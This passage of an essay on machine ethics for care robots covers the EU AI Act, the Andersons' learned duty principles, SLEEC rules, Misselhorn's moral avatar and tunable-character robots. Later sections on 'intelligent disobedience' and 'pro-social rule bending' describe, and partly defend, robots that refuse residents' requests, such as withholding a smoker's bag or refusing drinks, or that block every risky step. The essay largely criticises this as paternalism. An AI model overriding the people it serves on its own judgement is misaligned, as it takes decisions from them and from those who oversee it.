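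When the robot goes to Mrs Vega first, it uses information about her frailty but does not exploit it, because the decision neither distorts her behaviour nor harms her. Mr Holt has to wait longer, but the robot does not manipulate him either. The case would be less clear if the robot kept Mrs Vega in bed by falsely telling her that somebody was on the way. That would exploit her condition to change her behaviour, and it might harm her if she lay there for hours. *Recital 29* of the Act says that the ban should not affect medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows the law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. A robot that coaxed her, with her agreement, through exercises her physiotherapist had prescribed would therefore be much less likely to breach the ban.

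The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the Act's prohibited practices, so there was no decided case about a care robot. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting a vulnerability, but its wording does not oblige a home to give frail residents extra weight. A robot that answered calls strictly in order and left Mrs Vega to walk to the bathroom alone would not breach it, even though the robot ignored her vulnerability.

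## Moral principles written as rules or learned from cases

The AI Act doesn't specify whose call a care home should answer first, so the robot's moral principles have to come from somewhere else. Someone could write them as rules, or a machine could derive them from cases people have already judged. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked on both methods for more than a decade.

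### From one sum to several duties

A night caregiver who consulted Jeremy, their early advice program, about Mrs Vega and Mr Holt might enter these values and probabilities, which the program multiplies and adds up:

| The robot goes to | Mrs Vega | Mr Holt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Vega | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 |
| Mr Holt | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.2 |

Jeremy would recommend Mr Holt. A fall scores −2 however bad the injury, because that is the lowest value the program accepts. Even if the caregiver rated the fall as very likely (0.8), the totals would only tie.

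Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, grant that the utilitarian theory behind Jeremy is consistent and complete. They reject it because it conflicts with what most ethicists believe. For example, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, also worry about justice, because what people deserve depends on the past, while a theory like this counts only future consequences. If Mr Holt had waited every evening for a month, that would change Jeremy's totals only if it made the next wait upset him more.

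They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties in 1930. Each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The duties are to do good (*beneficence*), avoid harm (*nonmaleficence*), keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve and improve oneself. Several could apply in the corridor. The danger to Mrs Vega involves nonmaleficence. If the robot told Mr Holt earlier that he would be next, it has a promise to keep, and if it kept him waiting without good reason, it may owe him amends.

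Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by calling the convenient duty the most important. A robot also has no intuition to consult. They therefore adapted John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a philosopher generalises from judgements about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases and revises it where it fails. In their version, a machine would do the generalising.

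### The medication dilemma

The program MedEthEx advises healthcare workers on one kind of problem. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program's duties come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. It uses only the first three because the dilemma concerns a single patient. Anderson and colleagues left justice, the duty most relevant to Mr Holt's complaint, to future work.

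Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. In Anderson and Anderson's example, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he risks complications, though probably not severe ones.

| Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
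| Try to persuade him | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Simple addition would favour persuasion by 1 to 0. But according to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would accept the refusal because the decision is fully his own.

Much of the judgement lies in scoring autonomy. Accepting a refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous but only +1 if it is not. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. Suppose Mrs Vega refused a tablet because fetching it would bother the staff. One nurse might see a considered preference, another an irrational fear of being a burden, and they would enter different scores. Her failing memory might even put her outside the program's scope, since MedEthEx assumes that the patient is competent.

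### Learning a principle from four cases

The dilemma has 18 possible profiles. A refusal can lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. It can cost the patient no benefit, some benefit or a great deal. And it is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 combinations. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the answers to four of them:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Scores for accepting (autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence) | Scores for trying again | Right answer |
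|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, out of a resignation that his doctor attributes to depression | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

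One way to learn moral principles from cases is *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for a rule about the differences. The rule must be true whenever the first action is better, and false when the two actions are swapped.

Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* illustrates the procedure with a single duty that an action either satisfies (+1) or violates (−1). When one action satisfies the duty and the other violates it, subtracting the second score from the first gives 2 if the better action is first and −2 if it is second. The program starts with the most general rule, that any action is preferable to any other, which means the difference must be at least −2. This rule also accepts the wrong answer, so the program raises the minimum to −1 to exclude it. An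 action would still count as preferable to another with the same score, so once the examples include such ties, the program raises the minimum to 1. Because the program makes the rule only as strict as its examples require, the rule may be wrong about new cases.

MedEthEx arrived at four sufficient conditions. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
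- It leads by at least 1 on nonmaleficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 3 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy.

For the man with the religious objection, accepting his decision scores 2 − (−1) = 3 points higher on autonomy than challenging it, which is enough to favor accepting. In words, Anderson and colleagues' principle is that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision "if it isn't fully autonomous" and there is "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence".

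The principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14 profiles too. That is less surprising once the 18 are sorted:

| Kind of refusal | Profiles | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 9 | Accept |
| Not fully autonomous, some or severe harm | 6 | Try again |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, great loss of benefit | 1 | Try again |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, little or no loss of benefit | 2 | Accept |

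The program found the boundaries between the rows, which is a real result, but its four training cases included a well-chosen example from each row.

Anderson and colleagues say that weighting each duty would not be expressive enough, and the arithmetic supports this. Let a, h and b be positive weights for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. Accepting the refusal of the life-saving antibiotic requires 3a > 4h + 4b. Challenging a less autonomous refusal that leads to some harm but no loss of benefit requires 2h > 2a. No weights can satisfy both conditions. However, if a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1, 1.1 and 0.6 would reproduce all 18 answers. Whether weights can capture a moral view therefore depends partly on the scale used to score the duties, and the same is true of a vulnerability weight.

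### When the robot should notify a doctor

EthEl, the next system, reminds patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. It then notifies an overseer instead of trying again. In 2010 the Andersons programmed the principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, hand over the medicine and email the overseer, usually a doctor. They believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

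In *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), the overseer enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest good it could do, and how long it would take for that harm to occur and that good to be lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how the duty scores change over time. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes preferable to staying silent, and contacts the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

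By then, the principle was that a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision "whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm" or would "severely violate the duty of promoting patient welfare". It no longer included the condition that the decision isn't fully autonomous. A doctor following the 2006 principle accepts a patient's religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, but a robot following the 2010 principle would challenge the same patient, because accepting his refusal would fail to prevent harm.

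*GENETH*, which describes a program for building such principles in conversation with an ethicist, partly explains the difference in a footnote, which states that the reminder dilemma needs fewer gradations of autonomy than the original one. This may be right, since a doctor who receives an alert can still accept the refusal. But Mrs Vega objects to the alert itself, and for her the difference between a firm refusal and a confused one matters a great deal.

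GenEth starts without any duties and adds them as cases require. The ethicist first entered a case in which a patient would be harmed without a medicine, and the program inferred a duty to minimise harm. In the next case the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the ethicist judged that the robot should not notify anyone. Benefit alone couldn't justify that judgment, so the program prompted the ethicist for a reason to stay silent, and the ethicist added respect for autonomy. A third patient stood to lose a great benefit. The right answer this time was to notify someone, but the case had the same scores as the second, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. Finally, a case in which the patient didn't respond at all led to a duty to maximise interaction.

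In the resulting principle, notifying is preferable if it leads by at least 1 on preventing harm, by at least 1 on interaction or by at least 3 on benefit. (A further condition covers cases in which it trails only slightly on every duty.) For residents of the care home, the choice between notifying a doctor and waiting would look like this:

| Situation | Lead for notifying on harm | On benefit | On autonomy | On interaction | Robot's action |
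|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Vega refuses a heart tablet and would come to harm without it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Mr Holt refuses a cream that would ease his back a little | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Wait |
| Mr Holt refuses a medicine that would end severe symptoms | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Mr Holt doesn't respond when the robot offers the cream | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Notify |

### Sorting actions by duty

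A principle that compares two actions can also rank a longer list, by comparing the actions in pairs. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe a system built this way, both in simulation and on a real robot. Their slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six actions and seven duties. The robot registers facts such as a low battery, the time for a reminder or a patient who hasn't moved for a long time, and converts them into scores. In the example on the slides, three duties score 0 for every action: avoiding harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility. The other four look like this:

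| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good for the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. The only difference between reminding and seeking a task is that reminding honours a commitment while seeking a task does some unspecified good, so the principle must rank the commitment higher at these levels. When the facts change, the robot scores and sorts the actions again.

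Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine such a robot among several residents. It visits them in turn, fetches a book for one and interrupts its round to find a nurse for another who is in distress. When one man puts off taking a medicine, the robot accepts this at first. It later learns that he will soon be in great pain without the medicine, reminds him again and, when he ignores the reminder, informs a nurse. The scenario shows how urgency can reorder a list of jobs, but it never includes two residents in distress at once. If two such residents' calls had equal scores, the robot could choose either, because the system treats actions of equal rank as interchangeable.

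### What a choice between two residents would need

*Robot Be Good* opens with such a conflict. Two residents want the television remote, and the robot gives it to the one who didn't get to watch her favourite programme the day before. Anderson and Anderson call this scenario theoretical. An illustration in the article lists "be fair" among a robot's ethical criteria, but the robot they built had three duties, which concerned benefit, harm and autonomy. None of the seven duties on the later slides concerns fairness either.

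The principle from GenEth gives contradictory results when applied directly to the corridor. Going to Mrs Vega prevents a harm (+1) but forgoes a great benefit to Mr Holt (−2). Going to Mr Holt does the opposite (−1 and +2). Under the principle, a lead of 2 on harm makes visiting Mrs Vega preferable, but a lead of 4 on benefit also makes visiting Mr Holt preferable. No training case had set harm against benefit, because in the medication dilemma both count in favour of notifying.

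To choose fairly, a robot would need a separate action for each resident, since "seek a task" doesn't specify whose task. It would also need scores for how each action affects everyone, since the slides refer throughout to "the patient". It would need to remember who waited yesterday, which the facts on the slides don't include, to tell whether a resident has been passed over. Finally, it would need a duty of fairness and cases that show how far that duty extends.

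In these cases, preventing harm could score from −2 to +2, and fairness could score +1 if the robot helps someone it has passed over and −1 if it passes them over again.

1. Neither resident has waited. Mrs Vega could fall, and Mr Holt wants water. The nurses choose Mrs Vega, who leads by 4 on harm.
2. Neither is in danger, but Mr Holt has waited before. The nurses choose him, and he leads by 2 on fairness.

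A learning program could learn the rule that a lead of 1 on either duty is enough to put a person first. That rule fits both cases, but tonight it would put both Mrs Vega and Mr Holt first, because she leads by 4 on harm and he leads by 2 on fairness. If the nurses say that Mrs Vega should come first, the program must limit the fairness condition, for example to cases in which the person trails by no more than 3 on harm.

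The robot would then go to Mrs Vega on any evening like this one, however often Mr Holt had waited, because +1 is the highest fairness score. To give him a turn eventually, the nurses would need a wider scale and a case in which he had waited so often that he should go first. They might instead guarantee him a minimum service rate without changing the principle.

Designers could account for vulnerability in the harm score, which should be higher for someone who cannot break a fall, or through a separate duty to protect people who can't protect themselves. Doing both would risk counting Mrs Vega's frailty twice, as would combining the harm score with a vulnerability weight.

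### Rules with exceptions

Designers can also write the exceptions themselves. *SLEEC rules* take their name from the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Each rule pairs a trigger with a response and adds exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. One for Mrs Vega might read:

- When she gets up at night, the robot alerts the caregiver,
- unless she has asked for no alert, in which case it waits outside her door,
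- unless she falls, in which case it alerts the caregiver within one minute.

The exception for her request could rest on a legal right to refuse help as well as on ethics. An empathetic norm might also call for the robot to speak to her if she sounds frightened, and a cultural norm might determine whether a male caregiver may enter while she is undressed.

With many such rules, nobody can foresee every combination. In formal checking, designers translate the rules into logic, and a program searches all the situations that the translation allows. Suppose one rule forbids alerts from a room for ten minutes after a resident asks for privacy, and another requires an alert within a minute of a fall. If Mrs Vega asks for privacy and falls two minutes later, the robot cannot obey both rules. The program would find that conflict, and could also find rules that never make a difference. If the designers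 add an exception and the search finds no more conflicts, they have proved that the rules are free of them. Given a model of the robot's control software, they can also prove that everything the model could do obeys the rules.

A proof that a care robot follows its rules covers only what the designers have modelled. It cannot show that a bed sensor will detect a fall, or that ten minutes is the right amount of privacy to give a resident. A rule that always sent the robot to the oldest resident could pass every check, even if another resident needed help more.

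Checking is still useful for fairness. If a rule requires the robot to reach every caller within five minutes, and each visit takes six, two simultaneous calls make the rule impossible to obey. A checker with the right model would report this before the robot entered service. The home would then have to decide explicitly who should wait, since the checker can't make that decision.

### Why ethicists should decide

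All of the Andersons' principles depend on somebody knowing the right answers to the training cases. For MedEthEx, the answers came from the published work of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. A resident might reasonably question their authority to decide how a robot treats her.

Anderson and Anderson give three replies to the related worry that ethicists disagree. One is that disputes over issues such as abortion hide a large area of agreement, for example that slavery is wrong. This is true but of little help here, because people who agree about slavery can still disagree about how to weigh the need for a walking frame against the need for a bottle of water. A more convincing reply is that writing down the features of a dilemma will either resolve a disagreement or reveal exactly what it is about. If two nurses disagree about tonight's calls, the scores would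 show whether they differ over how dangerous the walk is or over how much Mr Holt's earlier wait matters.

Their remaining reply is that machines should probably not act at all where ethicists disagree. In a care home, the robot could pass the choice to the caregiver. But if she is busy upstairs and the robot does nothing, Mrs Vega is still left to walk alone.

Anderson and colleagues expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. That seems plausible for reminders, where nearly everyone wants a robot to help without nagging. It is less plausible when two residents compete for one robot, because the disagreement is then about what the residents owe each other. The 2006 paper left open whether bioethicists agree about justice. Misselhorn's more modest defence is that a machine with a limited job needs principles only for that job,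 so systematising part of morality may be enough.

None of these replies shows that the judges must be ethicists. The learning method would work just as well with cases that nurses or residents had judged, and a home could store a resident's own priorities in an ethical profile. Ethicists may be better at spotting inconsistencies and have less at stake than Mr Holt, but they know less about waiting for a painkiller.

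### Missing values and rigid principles

There is a good answer to the objection that GenEth's designers might leave out a value. When two cases have the same scores but different right answers, something must be missing, and the program prompts for it. This works only if somebody enters the revealing case. If no ethicist thinks of a woman who is embarrassed to have a machine accompany her to the bathroom, no contradiction will arise and the program will never prompt for the missing value. Fairness is easy to miss in the same way as long as every case concerns a single patient. The choice of starting point can also be contentious. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents a later program from Munich that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions, and explains why choosing a moral theory for it is hard.

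Rigidity is a more serious problem for the reminder principle. Its harm scale runs only from −1 to +1, so a missed tablet scores the same whether it would cause a mild headache or a stroke. The robot notifies the doctor in both cases, whatever the patient wants. An ethicist could correct this by entering the headache as a case for waiting, which would require a wider scale. But the learning took place while the designers were writing the Nao's software, so the robot couldn't make that correction itself.

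That is somewhat safer, since residents who complain loudly can't gradually retrain the robot in their favour. Anderson and Anderson also explain that each condition in a principle can be traced to the cases that produced it. If Mr Holt asked why he had to wait, the staff could show him the case that decided it. He might then point out that the man in that case, unlike him, hadn't already waited once that evening, and the staff could add his evening as a new case.

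## Fitting the robot's values to one resident

A new case would change the robot's principle for everyone in the home, including residents who weigh pain, risk and privacy differently from Mr Holt. Misselhorn sees this as a basic weakness of the Andersons' approach. She argues that everyone has a right to make their own moral decisions, because reasonable people disagree about moral questions even after careful thought. This right is especially important in care, where many decisions mainly affect the person being cared for. If experts alone decide how a robot should treat that person, they are being paternalistic. The Andersons later gave public opinion some influence, but in Misselhorn's view that only adds the majority's paternalism to the experts'.

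The alternative is to give the robot an *ethical profile*, a record of which moral considerations a person ranks above others in a given context.

### A moral avatar

Misselhorn proposes a domestic care robot that would act as its user's *moral avatar*, an extension of the user's own moral character. She describes a design, not a working machine. It would work like this:

1. The designers start from a fixed list of values. They take it from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need in order to flourish and are morally entitled to. Examples are life, bodily health, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life.
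2. Researchers interview people who need care to find out what these values mean in their daily lives.
3. Each user works through scenarios in which the values conflict. If the user hasn't moved for a while, how soon and how insistently should the robot check? Should it monitor their health all the time and report to a hospital?
4. From the answers, the robot infers how the user ranks the values, and it applies that ranking to new situations.
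5. The user keeps correcting the robot by rating its decisions, and can override any of them at any time.

Suppose Mr Holt says in the scenarios that the robot may nag him about exercise but may not send his readings to anyone. The robot would infer that he ranks privacy above a small gain in health. If he later spent a whole afternoon in his armchair, it might suggest a walk but would not tell the nurse.

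The robot could also learn his ranking by watching him, which would spare him the questions. Misselhorn prefers the scenarios because watching might violate the privacy he values. A worry drawn from Kant is that people who delegate moral decisions to a machine give up some of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that answering the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement, and that the avatar decides only when the user cannot. The second point holds for a reminder to someone who has forgotten a tablet, but it is less convincing when the user is awake and the robot could ask.

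### Residents who cannot train an avatar

Misselhorn limits the avatar to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, and who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. Mr Holt could train one, but Mrs Vega's failing memory may already rule her out, and will do so if it gets worse.

This leaves out many of the most vulnerable people. Someone with advanced dementia is also less able than Mr Holt to correct a robot that has misjudged them, so the avatar would give the most control to residents who already have the most.

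Mrs Vega could record her values now, while she still can. But Misselhorn argues for consulting old people directly because people's values change over their lives in ways they find hard to anticipate. A woman who puts independence first today may most want company in three years, when she has become afraid at night. If she can no longer use the override, a relative or nurse will have to notice the change and update the profile, which will then partly record that person's values.

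A more modest approach would be to keep asking Mrs Vega small questions. She may be unable to rank privacy against health in general but still know whether she wants the bathroom door closed tonight.

### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) proposed a design and ran a simulation in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. Virtue ethics judges people by their character and holds that they learn to act well by observing good examples. In this software, three numbers represent the robot's character, and the good example is an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience.

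The simulation uses a version of the medication dilemma in which the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose for later review, or remind the resident again. A rule checker tests each option against two rules: the robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

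Another part of the program scores each option for autonomy and wellbeing. Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy, only recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and alerting the care worker scores −0.7. Each further reminder subtracts another 0.1, so the seventh scores as low for autonomy as an alert. These scores are the designers' assumptions, and a resident who hates nagging might set the limit at two reminders. The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has already missed.

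The program then searches the practitioner's judgements, which it stores as cases, for the three most similar ones and returns a verdict on the option and the value behind it. If this verdict matches the one from the rules, the robot follows it. The robot's character, which consists of one setting each for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks, matters only when the two verdicts differ.

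### Bending a rule over a painkiller

Suppose Mr Holt's back is better one evening. The robot reminds him about his painkiller, and he says yes but leaves it in the box. The robot reminds him again and the same thing happens. Under the second rule it must now alert the care worker. However, the practitioner's verdict for a medicine of low importance is to record the missed dose and leave the resident alone. Assume that the reason was autonomy. Before it breaks the rule, the robot makes three checks:

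- *Whether recording does enough for autonomy.* It scores 0.5. The higher the autonomy setting, the smaller the score the robot requires, so a robot that strongly favours autonomy accepts this.
- *Whether it does too much damage to wellbeing.* The lowest acceptable score is (w − 10) ÷ 10, where w is the wellbeing setting. A setting of 4 allows anything down to −0.6. By the paper's formula, leaving one painkiller untaken scores roughly −0.5, which is just acceptable.
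- *Whether the risk is too high.* The limit is (e^(r/4.17) − 1) ÷ 10, where r is the risk setting. It is only 0.23 at a setting of 5 but reaches 1 at a setting of 10. A robot with a high setting accepts the risk.

The robot therefore records the missed dose and doesn't alert anyone. Ramanayake and Nallur call this *pro-social rule bending*. The robot can explain which rule it broke and why, and staff can look up the practitioner's cases that influenced the decision. A robot with the same autonomy setting but little tolerance for risk would fail the last check and go on reminding Mr Holt.

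### The simulated robots and the ethicists' ratings

Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters in six cases. The importance of the medicine was low (such as a painkiller), medium (blood pressure medicine) or high (insulin), and the resident had already missed two doses or none. In every run, the resident kept postponing and acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine. In the table, an early alert comes after the first time the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine, and a late alert comes after the second.

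| Medicine and doses already missed | Practitioner | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, takes risks | Moderate on all three | Wellbeing first, takes risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Record | Keeps reminding | Records | Records | Late alert |
| Painkiller, two | Record | Keeps reminding | Records | Keeps reminding | Early alert |
| Blood pressure medicine, none | Late alert | Late alert | Late alert | Late alert | Early alert |
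| Blood pressure medicine, two | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert |
| Insulin, none or two | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert | Early alert |

In the most serious cases the character made no difference, because the practitioner agreed with the rule. This prevents a badly chosen setting from doing much damage. It also means that no setting would make the robot keep quiet about insulin, even for a resident who wants above all to be left alone.

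When the resident had already missed two painkillers, the robot with the moderate character oddly kept reminding them indefinitely, because its wellbeing and autonomy settings ruled out both recording a third missed dose and sending an alert. Recording it scores roughly −0.75 on wellbeing, which is too low for any wellbeing setting above 2.5. An alert scores −0.7 on autonomy, which is too low for any autonomy setting above 3 once the practitioner has opposed the alert for the sake of autonomy.

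Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of their 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5. The only rating below 3 was a 2, which one ethicist gave to the moderate robot's nagging. The two gave the same rating in half of the 24 comparisons.

A high rating doesn't show that the robot's character suited the resident, because the ethicists had to take the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion into account, and so were partly judging whether the robot had kept to its settings. For the painkiller with no earlier missed doses, they gave opposite actions similar ratings: 4 and 4 to the moderate robot for recording, and 4 and 3 to the wellbeing robot for alerting. One ethicist gave the autonomy-first robots only 3 for reporting the blood pressure medicine after two missed doses, because the ethicist thought robots with that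 character should have overruled the practitioner. The simulated resident also had no reasons for refusing the medicine.

Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that three settings cannot describe every reasonable set of values. No combination of them would make the robot alert someone early about a missed painkiller but only record a missed blood pressure tablet. Mr Holt might want that, since his back hurts now and he considers his blood pressure his own business. To respect this, the robot would need separate settings for pain and long-term health.

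The care facility chooses the robot's settings. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine one facility choosing a robot that takes risks to preserve residents' autonomy and another choosing a cautious one. The same software could store separate settings for each resident, but then someone would have to decide who may change them.

### Disobeying for a good reason

A guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its owner tells it to. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should be able to do the same. In earlier work by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, robots weighed the consequences of a command and explained a refusal. Mirsky extends the check to the plan behind the command. For example, a guide robot might find the next turn safe but detect that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage, and propose another route at once.

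*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to an imaginary resident, Mohammed. He has breathing problems and depression, misses smoking, and lives in a home that forbids it. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag. The robot has a standing goal of protecting his health and an immediate goal of helping him relax. It offers him chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it infers that he plans to smoke. It finds that this plan conflicts with his health, so it refuses, explains why, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse.

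Each step could go wrong. Paster and colleagues point out that the bag might contain a phone. They also acknowledge that the model assumes Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke. The home can reasonably forbid smoking indoors to protect other residents, but the bag is his. The robot could bring it and remind him of the rule, which would enforce the ban without withholding his property on a guess.

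The guide dog's owner doesn't want to be hit by the car, so the dog does what the owner would choose if they could see it. The robot's case is different because Mohammed knows what smoking does to his lungs. If he still wants a cigarette, the robot is overruling his values, which is much harder to justify than correcting for something he doesn't know.

The same assumption appears in the mathematics. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a person who proposes actions and an assistant that either obeys or blocks them. The person scores 1 for reaching their goal and −1 for coming to harm. The assistant scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. Only the assistant can tell which actions are harmful. The game puts every action into one of three groups: those that reach the goal, those that harm the person and those that do neither.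 Mohammed's cigarette both reaches his goal and harms him, so the game cannot represent it.

Hornig and Mirsky also describe *safety traps*, in which the assistant prevents all harm but the person never reaches the goal. If Mrs Vega's walking frame had a brake that locked whenever a step looked risky, and every route to the bathroom looked risky, she would never fall, but she would never reach the bathroom either. The assistant in the game gains from such a trap because it scores a point each time it blocks something harmful. Hornig and Mirsky show that the best strategies lead the person to the goal if a safe path exists. But this result assumes that the assistant recognises harm correctly, and they warn that real systems make mistakes.

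A robot can also obey at first and disobey later. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022), a patient tells a monitoring robot not to follow them into the bathroom. The robot could wait outside and go in only if the patient exceeds their usual time by more than, say, one standard deviation. That limit is probably too short. If the times follow a normal distribution, the robot would walk in on about one harmless visit in six. With a limit of two standard deviations, it would walk in on about one in 44, but someone who had fallen would wait longer for help. Mrs Vega could choose between these limits herself if somebody explained them to her.

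### Who decides about a drink

More people have a claim to decide in the case of a patient who orders alcohol. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (Millar, 2016) describes Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm and rents a care robot so that she can leave hospital early. When she keeps asking for drinks, the robot refuses to bring any more, for her own safety.

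Millar objects that this is paternalism. Without the injury, Mia would get the drink herself, and a home care nurse would advise her to drink less but would not normally control how much she drank. Refusing her a drink could also harm her, since she may go into withdrawal. But the manufacturer fears a lawsuit, and her doctors fear another fall. Millar concludes that Mia should set the limit, with or without expert advice. The robot could still ask her to perform a task about as hard as getting up for another bottle, and refuse her the drink if she failed.

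Millar gives the doctors' fear less weight because Mia would risk falling when drunk whether or not she had a robot. But with a broken pelvis she can't easily reach the bottle, so the robot does add to the risk. The proposed test is meant to stop her where her own body normally would have, but it doesn't check whether she wants to drink this much. In the morning Mia might set a limit of two glasses, then demand a fourth in the afternoon. An avatar would then have to choose between her profile and her override. Misselhorn's design gives Mia the final decision, even though Misselhorn defines personal autonomy as living by one's most cherished values, and drinking a fourth glass may not fit Mia's.

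*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) proposes general rules for such refusals. A robot must always give its reasons. The user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people. The paper describes an alcoholic's request for a beer as a clash of autonomy, and the user may overrule the refusal after discussing it with the robot and accepting liability. But it also says that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. The two positions are compatible if the user must understand the danger before overruling the robot.

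Many people think that whether a care robot should obey a resident depends on who owns the robot. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports 325 responses to an Open Roboethics initiative reader poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who wants a drink but can't fetch things for herself, and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. More than three quarters said the robot should obey at least sometimes if Emma owns it, but fewer than half said so if someone else does. Almost half of those who wanted Emma's own robot always to obey said that a robot belonging to someone else never should. But when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split. Readers chose whether to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the public.

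Ownership seems relevant to what the owner has to provide. A hospital can reasonably decline to have its equipment serve vodka, but that doesn't mean it may decide whether Emma drinks. If the robot refuses, she can still decide for herself as long as someone else, such as a neighbour, can bring her a bottle, but not if the robot has replaced everyone who used to help her. Care home residents depend on a robot that the home owns, so ownership is a poor reason for giving the home the final say.

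Relatives may have paid for the robot, and they often know whether a request is typical of the resident. That is a reason to ask them for information, but not to let them decide for a resident who can decide for herself. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that a robot that acts only for a guardian may violate a patient's human rights. They also warn against unlimited obedience, giving the example of a bedridden man who orders a robot to drop him from a balcony. The care home has the strongest claim where its rules protect other residents or staff. Where the risk falls mainly on a resident who understands it, the robot should normally follow the resident's values, though the balcony example shows that this has limits.

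*Ethics 4.0* (2023), a study of how people judge human and robot healthcare workers, found that workers who respected a patient's autonomy seemed warmer but less competent and less trustworthy than workers who decided for the patient's good. A care home that chose the robot its visitors trusted most might therefore end up with one that overrules its residents.

### Preferences and moral reasons

This assumes that a resident's profile records something the robot should obey. An objector could say that it records only the resident's preferences, and that wanting something doesn't make it right.

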